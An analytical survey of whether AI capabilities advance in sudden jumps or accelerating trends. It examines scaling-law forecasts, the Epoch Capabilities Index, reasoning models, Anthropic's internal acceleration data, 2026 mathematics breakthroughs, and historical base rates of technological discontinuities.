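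With the extra models filling in the gaps, scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent rose steeply but smoothly instead of suddenly. Ruan and colleagues could often use weaker models, scoring only slightly above chance, to predict where the rise would occur. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse, because some model families gain more ability from the same compute than others.

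The researchers published their curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well, which is stronger evidence than a fit to old data. But the curves need a model's results on other benchmarks as input, so forecasting a model that nobody has trained yet would require forecasting those results first. The method also gives little help if no model has scored above chance.

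### Tests of prediction in 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had linked task scores to loss. Only 18 (39%) followed the simple curve that forecasts of task scores assume. On the rest, scores fell as models grew, were noisy, showed no trend, or rose steeply in an S-curve.

The 39% is a harsh measure of methods like Ruan's, which predict S-curves. But Lourie and colleagues also found that the pattern for a single task can change with details of the test. Scores on a benchmark of common-sense questions rose and fell irregularly in one project and followed a clean curve in another. The projects differed in model design, prompt wording and the number of answer options, so a forecaster can't assume that a curve from one laboratory's tests will hold in another's.

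Forecasts across public models are also difficult because, as Zhang and colleagues note, training after the main stage makes models with similar compute differ widely. Some developers also train on material close to the benchmarks, which can make scores look more predictable than they are and distort comparisons over time. In August 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments* still concluded that well-chosen measures reduce irregular results but don't remove them.

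The most far-sighted forecasts so far come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Their idea is to help small models until they can score at all. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words visible, very small models already solve some GSM8K problems, and scores rise smoothly as more words appear. Extra help has much the same effect as extra compute, so the researchers fit one curve to both:

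score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. F is the floor score that weak models get, L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve, and the βs set its slope and position. Setting H to zero gives the forecast without help.

They tested this on a series of models built to the same recipe, whose unaided scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until training reached about 10²² operations. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within three points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points, and it still missed by 12 when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the typical error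 was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

At the recent pace of compute growth, a thousandfold lead would give more than four years' warning, far more than the months that Snell and colleagues achieved. In practice the warning would be shorter, because the curve applies only if data and methods stay fixed, and developers change both within months. The best forecast also relied on a stronger model that was given the solution and influenced the small model's choice of words. Even the simpler hints require somebody to already have a correct solution to each problem.

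The larger models already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues made these forecasts, so unlike Ruan's published predictions, the forecasts were tested on known outcomes. Their main results also leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero without help. A warning would be most valuable in those cases, but we don't yet know how well hints would work there.

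## Reasoning models and the question of a jump or a faster trend

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they were about nine months ahead of the trend of earlier models. The best models have since improved more than twice as fast as before, so the faster pace soon mattered more than the initial jump.

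### What changed in late 2024

An ordinary language model starts writing its answer immediately, and an early mistake usually stays in the answer. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps, often using thousands of words, and can detect a mistake and try another approach along the way.

Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 84, and a model gets it right in three of 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with 84. Training then makes the steps in the three successful attempts more likely and those in the other 13 less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, but the method needs an automatic way to check the results. Checking is easy for problems with a known answer and for computer programs that must pass a set of tests, but much harder for an essay or a business plan.

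Reasoning models also tend to do better the longer they work, so developers can improve accuracy by using more computing power per answer. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and the extra computing per answer all arrived within a few months. This makes their effects on the trend hard to separate.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Few benchmarks are useful for more than a couple of years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The ECI gets around this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Lewis gives the equation:

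score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is again an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

With α set to 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. If models A and B get these scores on the same benchmark, A is three units ahead of B. Suppose A then scores 27% on a harder benchmark and a newer model scores 88%. The newer model is three units ahead of A and therefore six ahead of B, even if it was never tested on the first benchmark. B would score about 2% on the harder benchmark, and we could learn very little about B from that score alone.

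Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

### Eight curves and four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

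The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and one consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The remaining five steepened gradually, some barely and one so fast that it reached infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve to the early models only, measured its error on the later ones, added one more data point and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

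The two separate lines gave the best forecasts overall on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other line. Several steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break in September 2024.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change reliably.

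The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work. But a program can also score WeirdML's tasks, so automatic checking does not guarantee faster progress. Whether developers have trained on similar tasks may matter more.

### A jump worth nine months

Epoch AI updated its fit of the two lines in September 2026, using 10 record-setting models without reasoning and 13 with it.

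| | Models without reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line on 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |
| Points gained per year | 6.4 | 14.2 |

On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the two lines were 4.7 points apart. At 6.4 points a year, non-reasoning models would have needed about nine months to gain that much.

The gap between the reasoning line and the extended older line then grew by 7.8 points a year. After about seven months, the faster pace had added as much as the jump. By June 2026, the gap was 18 points, equal to almost three years of progress at the old pace, and the jump accounted for only about a quarter of it. After AlexNet, the faster pace of progress on ImageNet also soon added more than the initial gain.

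The nine-month figure depends on which earlier trend is used. AI Impacts' formula uses actual records instead of fitted lines. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, 12 weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130.0. Measured against a trend of 6.4 points a year, o1-mini was almost ten months ahead. But that trend includes models released after o1-mini, up to February 2025. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose by only 3.0 points a year, and o1-mini was two years ahead of that trend.

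A third estimate uses only the order of the models. GPT-4.5, the last model without reasoning to set a record, came out in February 2025 and scored 137.6, slightly above o1-mini. By this measure, the first reasoning models were five and a half months ahead of models without reasoning.

All three estimates are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To match ten years of progress at the old pace, o1-mini would have had to gain about 64 points, more than three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

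GPT-4.5's score also complicates the division into two groups, because part of the acceleration occurred in models without reasoning. Between June 2024 and February 2025, these models gained 7.6 points, a rate of 11 points a year and several times their earlier pace.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, placed the break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. It estimated that the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The researchers required the trend lines before and after the break to meet, which ruled out a jump, but the lines still fitted the records well.

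The early date may partly reflect the date assigned to one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The earlier data listed it with a score of 132.3 in May 2024. The newer data list two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. Placing that gain of about five points in September makes the spring of 2024 look much less like a turning point.

The faster pace is therefore better established than the separate jump, but it may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of task models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold on METR's older estimate. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute budget until it becomes a large share of that budget,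 after which it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

The public ECI showed no clear slowdown by September 2026. Among the models Epoch AI had scored, the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 points, from June. The fitted trend line had meanwhile reached 165.2, so the best public model was about ten weeks behind it, which is within the normal scatter.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks and compares only its own models. On this version, Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points higher than Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about half a year.

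*Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's estimates of how much faster progress had become. These estimates depend heavily on where the new trend begins.

| New trend begins with | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The higher ratio comes from a line that covers only two months, so it reflects the size of one step more than a new pace. Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with the trend up to Opus 4.6, a rise of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, was only one point above the line, but it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so isn't evidence about the pace of Anthropic's best models.

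Mythos Preview's gain looked ordinary on the public ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 points, which was converted from Anthropic's scores and was probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's fitted trend line was at 159.5 at the time, so the model was at most five or six weeks ahead of the trend.

The two results are compatible because they compare Mythos Preview with different predecessors. Opus 4.6 had been two points below Epoch AI's line at a time when OpenAI's models were in the lead. Mythos Preview moved Anthropic from slightly behind the field to slightly ahead of it, which was a large improvement for the company but a small one for the field. Similarly, Microsoft's 2011 speech network was far better than the group's own comparable recogniser but no better than the best systems.

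Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index also contains more programming, and Epoch AI's more mathematics, at the upper end. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better at software and worse at mathematics than their ECI scores suggest. But the software advantage was similar across most generations of Claude. An index with more programming would have raised the earlier models' scores too, so this can explain only part of the difference. On a security benchmark run by Microsoft, Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the trend line, according to *How good is Mythos?*.

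Todd considers four explanations for the step on Anthropic's index:

- It was chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had used unusually large amounts of compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.
- Models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, which would make progress speed up further.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

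He thought the first two most plausible. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Progress would have to be three times as fast to fit six months of it into two.

METR's time horizon could not settle whether progress had jumped or followed a faster trend, because its longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Todd estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at about 40 hours, and *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated it at 87 hours, both by extrapolating from scores on Anthropic's index.

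Even the figure for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a gap of more than a year of progress even if horizons grow tenfold a year. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to measure how long each task takes a person, so a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few good programmers can take a month off to do one.

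### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

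METR compared the new pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already included a year of reasoning models. The doubling is therefore in addition to much of the earlier acceleration.

The result also bears on whether Mythos Preview was a one-off step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with the same pace before and after it. METR's scores for unreleased models did not fit that pattern. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Including new unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. If Mythos had been a one-off step, later models would have lowered the estimate towards the old pace.

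Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best released model gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then gained 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as much, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. About three of the 15.6 points gained in the second period came from catching up with the leading model, because Sonnet 4.5 had been three points behind GPT-5, while Fable 5 led the field. Without them, the pace would have been 18 points a year, still faster than the general trend of 14. But the period is short, and ending it on a record makes the rise look steeper. The public scores therefore support an acceleration at Anthropic, but only weakly support a second acceleration across the field.

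METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

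METR's main figure could be too high for two reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which progress may be unusually fast, and the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot test the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's report is the best available evidence that progress sped up again in 2026, but it covers only one company.

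### Scales without natural units

Every ratio in this section assumes that a point on the index represents the same gain in ability at 160 as at 130. Lewis doubts this for a reason beyond the choice of S-curve. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. If newer benchmarks separate models that differ only slightly, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score, and the fit can place the newer models too far apart on the index.

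The factor α is meant to correct for this, since it can differ between benchmarks. But the correction works only if scores on all benchmarks follow S-curves that differ only in position and steepness, and real benchmarks fit that only roughly. Lewis therefore thinks that the 2024 accelerations on the ECI and on METR's time horizon could share a measurement flaw, and should not count as two independent confirmations. He also finds that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so the broad picture would look much the same if the index contained no information about the distances between them.

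This objection does not affect the estimate of the first reasoning models' lead, five and a half months, because that estimate uses only the order of the models. It matters more for claims that progress became two or three times as fast. A scale that stretches towards the top would make steady progress look like acceleration, both on the public index and on Anthropic's. There is no direct evidence of such stretching, but nobody can rule it out from the scores alone.

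### Mathematics in 2026

The best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest group of problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

This rise of more than 90 points in 14 months does not by itself show a jump. On the ECI's S-curve, models whose ability grew at a steady rate would score 5%, 22%, 60%, 89% and 98% at five equally spaced dates. Only scores from between the start and end of the 14 months could show whether the rise was sudden.

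Research mathematics has no top score. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, by Alberto, reports that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged AI models able to handle problems at about contest level. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, from Understanding AI, reports that in July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and that OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems soon afterwards.

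In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In October, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 more problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

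djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compared this wave with the historical record. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Easy counterexamples do not explain the wave. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

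Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year. At that pace, the six months brought more than 33 years of extra progress. Even at the old record of four a year, 32 solutions would have taken eight years. This is a far larger departure from trend than anything on the ECI, and measuring it requires no fitted scale. But the count combines many separate results, so it shows that the pace of solving problems changed, not that there was a single jump.

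The count also depends on more than the models' ability. Only complete proofs count, so steady improvement can produce none for years and then many at once, as with all-or-nothing benchmark scores. AI companies also probably chose famous problems on purpose, which would mean the top 100 were solved faster than mathematical problems in general.

Some of the ability may have existed before anyone used it. One of OpenAI's ten results in the summer was a proof that there exists a non-sofic group, a kind of infinite structure. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two already public models, Sol and Fable, then proved the same result when asked. They had some help, because the people asking now knew that such a group exists.

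The October release involved far more attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model solved roughly one in 11. Each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The company did not say which problems had defeated the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the results came from greater ability and how much from trying thousands of problems.

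By August 2026, discoveries had clearly sped up only in some fields. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* found a sharp rise in reported security flaws. For example, the encryption software OpenSSL had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. In mathematics, METR considered an acceleration likely but hard to measure. On a list of 100 open problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green, people solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In the first months of 2026, two more were solved and another was half solved.

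METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. Another measure was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. The best proven value fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only to 2.3713 in 2024.

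OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. That improvement took two years and would have taken 15 at the average pace since 1969, which puts it 13 years ahead of the trend. Measured against the pace since 1990, it was almost a thousand years ahead. The result therefore passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on either trend. The record goes back more than half a century, and no benchmark designer was involved. The jump is in what mathematicians can prove, though, and nobody has yet found a case in which the new method multiplies tables of numbers faster in practice.

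## How rare large jumps are and how well they have been foreseen

Large jumps have happened in many technologies, but they are rare on any single measure. AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends, from building heights to the speed of transatlantic messages, and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports another five clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the trend, but the earlier records were too short or noisy to make this remarkable. The two AI trends, chess ratings and ImageNet error rates, had no jump of even ten years.

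### A bomb and a ship

Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosives. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. They used a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and the project to build them cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. It is not clear that they made an explosion of a given size any cheaper, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

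The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand, and it ran at a loss for years. Grace compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which have a long record, and puts it about 400 years ahead of their trend. However, the warships had grown along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and extending that curve reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives about 40 years in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, but he measures ships by length and counts the years until somebody built a longer one.

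### Turning the counts into a rate

Twelve of the trends, about a third, contained a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound on the share of all technologies with such jumps, because it began with inventions that people suspected of being sudden, offered a reward for more suggestions, and only then gathered data.

To calculate a yearly rate, AI Impacts divides the number of jumps in each trend by its years on record, then averages across the trends. This accounts for the length of each record, since a trend with 5,000 years of history has had more chances to jump than one with 50.

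| Trend | Years on record | Jumps | Jumps per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 0.005 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The average of the last column is 0.0017. Pooling the trends instead gives two jumps in 5,250 years, or 0.0004 per year, because trend C then largely determines the result. For the real trends, AI Impacts gets an average of about 0.001 clear jumps of over a century per trend per year. Its pooled rate is around 0.0002, but this depends heavily on how many early centuries with poor data it includes.

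At a rate of 0.001 a year, a single measure has a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade, and someone who follows 100 unrelated measures for that long should expect to see one. A huge jump somewhere in AI is therefore less surprising than it sounds, because there are thousands of benchmarks and people mostly write about the ones that moved. The 2026 jump in matrix multiplication is harder to dismiss this way, because METR had chosen that record as one of its seven measures of algorithmic progress two months before OpenAI's model broke it. But the jump amounts to more than a century of progress only when measured against the slow pace since 1990, not against the pace over the record's whole history.

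The rate of large jumps differs greatly depending on whether it is counted per record or per year. About 1.4% of new data points in AI Impacts' trends were clear jumps of more than a century of progress at the previous pace. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the best scores on 24 AI benchmarks typically advanced every 2.5 to 3.3 months between 2023 and 2026. With four records a year, a rate of 1.4% per record would give each benchmark a century-sized jump every 18 years, while the per-year rate would give one every thousand years. One every 18 years is certainly too often, because on benchmarks that improve this fast, even a perfect score is usually only a few years ahead of the trend.

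Selecting promising cases pushes the rate up, and so does the choice of measures. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. They averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, against 0.7 for the other 22. A ship can be very large without being useful, so one ambitious engineer can break the record. AI benchmarks are probably closer to measures of how well a product does its main job. The six trends of that sort in the search had only two jumps between them, neither over a century. Some events also count more than once, since 63 events produced 88 jumps on overlapping measures.

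Gaps in the data lower the estimated rate. AI Impacts searched only part of the history of some trends, and it had to class even big departures as unclear where data were sparse. For example, book prices in England seem to have dropped sharply after the printing press arrived, but earlier prices are too uncertain for the drop to count. Averaging over millennia also hides that most of the jumps came after 1800. They have not obviously become more frequent since then, and seven of the nine clear events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

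Even within AI Impacts, views differ slightly on what these numbers mean for AI. The group calls the base rate for all technologies extremely low and finds no convincing argument for expecting more large jumps in AI. After the search, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

Jumps also tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic set a record for the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance. The record was 140 years ahead of the trend, and the average yearly gain then rose from 0.4 to 5.7 degrees. The link is partly automatic, because the first point of a much steeper trend often lies well above the old one. But progress on ImageNet after AlexNet fits the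 pattern, and Grace suggests that a jump should raise expectations of further fast progress.

### Sempere's list of 50 technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere (2020) tried to avoid picking technologies for their drama by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had been sudden. He thought 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be four technologies, or 8%.

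To estimate the yearly rate, he looked at how long technologies had existed before their first big jump, counting from the Industrial Revolution at the earliest. The average over 11 cases was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance per year for technologies that have a jump at some point. He expects about one in ten technologies to have a large and clear jump, so the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% per year.

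This matches AI Impacts' 0.001, but the two rates describe different things. Many of Sempere's technologies are whole fields, such as aviation or robotics, with dozens of possible measures. A jump somewhere in aviation is much more likely than a jump in one particular measure of it. A commenter from AI Impacts made this point and added that the group had investigated eight of the technologies on his list and found jumps in three. That is close to Sempere's guess of a third, though eight cases are too few to confirm it.

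For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large and clear jump at some point, with a chance of about 2% a year if there is one. Together these give 0.6% a year, six times his figure for technologies in general. He says he did not raise the estimate in a principled way, and one of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a jump, which commenters disputed. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier language model, released four months before, but its error was about on trend for a model of its size. Without GPT-3, much of the argument for a higher figure in AI disappears, at least on the evidence available in 2020.

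### Steady growth, stagnation and bursts

The broadest count within AI comes from Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), who gathered results on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Nearly half had results from only one or two dates, so the researchers classified only records with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 records from 654 benchmarks, some of which use several scores. An algorithm grouped these records by the shape of their curves.

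| Shape of the record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

More than a fifth of the records contain a burst, but few of these bursts are likely to be jumps of ten years or more. The algorithm sorted every curve into one of the three groups and did not measure bursts in years. Some flat stretches may also reflect a lack of interest, which Ott and colleagues list as a cause of stagnation, along with a lack of better methods and scores near the maximum. They give ImageNet as an example of steady growth, although the most famous jump in the field occurred on that benchmark.

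They also mapped the size of individual steps, using the formula

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (last record − first record)

If successive best scores on a benchmark are 90.0, 90.1, 90.2 and 90.9, the final step is only 0.7 points but makes up 78% of all recorded progress. The measure therefore picks out steps that are large relative to the benchmark's total progress, even if they are small in absolute terms. In language processing, large steps were slightly more common around 2018 and 2019, the time of BERT. There was no simple pattern in computer vision.

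No later count of large jumps seems to cover 2023 to 2026. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* counts how often records were broken but not by how much. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025 and finds that scores on all of them rose together. But the candidate curves, a straight line and two kinds of S-curve, are all smooth, so a jump would show up only as a poor fit.

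Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general ability rarely jumps and that dramatic jumps on single tasks are also rare, partly because performance rose by no more than 50 percentage points on most tasks with reported emergence. Fifty points is a very high threshold for a dramatic jump, since AlexNet's lead over its strongest rival was less than ten points.

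### Hanson on lumpy progress

Robin Hanson argues that AI progress is no lumpier than progress in other fields, meaning that it does not depend unusually heavily on a few large advances. In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness* (Hanson, 2018), he replies to Yudkowsky, who had presented AlphaGo Zero as evidence of sudden progress. Just as one large earthquake should not much change estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur, Hanson thinks one large advance is weak evidence about AI progress in general, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he accepts that AlphaGo was a lump, but no bigger than those computing had produced over the previous 70 years.

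AI Impacts' search partly supports his general view of innovation. Large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in the average trend, even though the group picked trends where it expected jumps. But in the trends that had such a jump, the share was 38%.

Hanson proposed using citations to test whether machine learning depends more on a few large advances than other fields do. In most fields, citations are spread among papers in nearly the same way, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning does depend more on large advances, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations.

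The evidence since then is indirect and does not clearly favour him. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that citations are more unequal among papers that use AI than among other papers in the same discipline. The top 20% of the AI papers receive about 80% of the citations. But most of the AI papers in that study apply AI to other sciences. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares AI's own branches, and finds that one constant in its fitted curves is much higher for computer vision and machine learning. That constant may partly reflect how many papers the two branches publish.

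Citations in computer science were also very unequal before deep learning. According to *The skewness of computer science* (2009), the most cited 3% of conference papers received more than half of all citations. This doesn't fit well with Hanson's remark in the 2019 interview that the most cited papers account for a relatively small part of the total.

Citations may be the wrong test of whether a field advances in large jumps. Hanson concedes that they could reflect an advance's rank within its field instead of its size, though he thinks this unlikely. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether the field advanced in jumps or smoothly. One of his readers raised the more basic problem that many small ideas can together produce a jump in performance, as they did with the first atomic bomb.

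Lumpiness matters for forecasts because it determines how much warning there will be. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson gives the example of human-level AI that is expected in 200 years. If it will arrive in one unpredictable lump, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year. If it needs thousands of small advances, the chance is practically zero. This reasoning depends heavily on the 200-year figure, which lumpiness does not help to estimate. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

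### What an observer could have known in 2011

Some jumps are predictable. In 1957, the first intercontinental missile cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, a jump of roughly 500 years. A ballistic missile flies most of its course without power, so it has to be very fast to go far. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the record for aircraft in 1945 was 288. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have forecast that the record would jump as soon as rockets could cross the ocean.

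At the end of 2011, deep networks were improving faster than the methods they would replace. They had won contests in recognising handwriting and traffic signs, and a Microsoft speech recogniser that used them made a third fewer errors than a comparable one that didn't. Graphics cards were making larger networks practical to train. An attentive observer could reasonably have expected deep networks to outperform hand-designed features on ordinary photographs within a few years.

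The date and size of the jump were much harder to predict. A network's accuracy on large photographs in 1,000 categories could not be calculated from its accuracy on small pictures of traffic signs, and nobody had published results on tasks between the two. The speech results suggested that a network might only match the best older systems.

Extending the trend in ImageNet's results would not have predicted AlexNet's performance. A straight line through the winning error rates of 2010 and 2011 gave 23.4% for 2012. AlexNet's error rate was seven points below that projection. The best program with hand-designed features, the approach behind the earlier winning results, was almost three points above it.

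### The MATH benchmark in 2022

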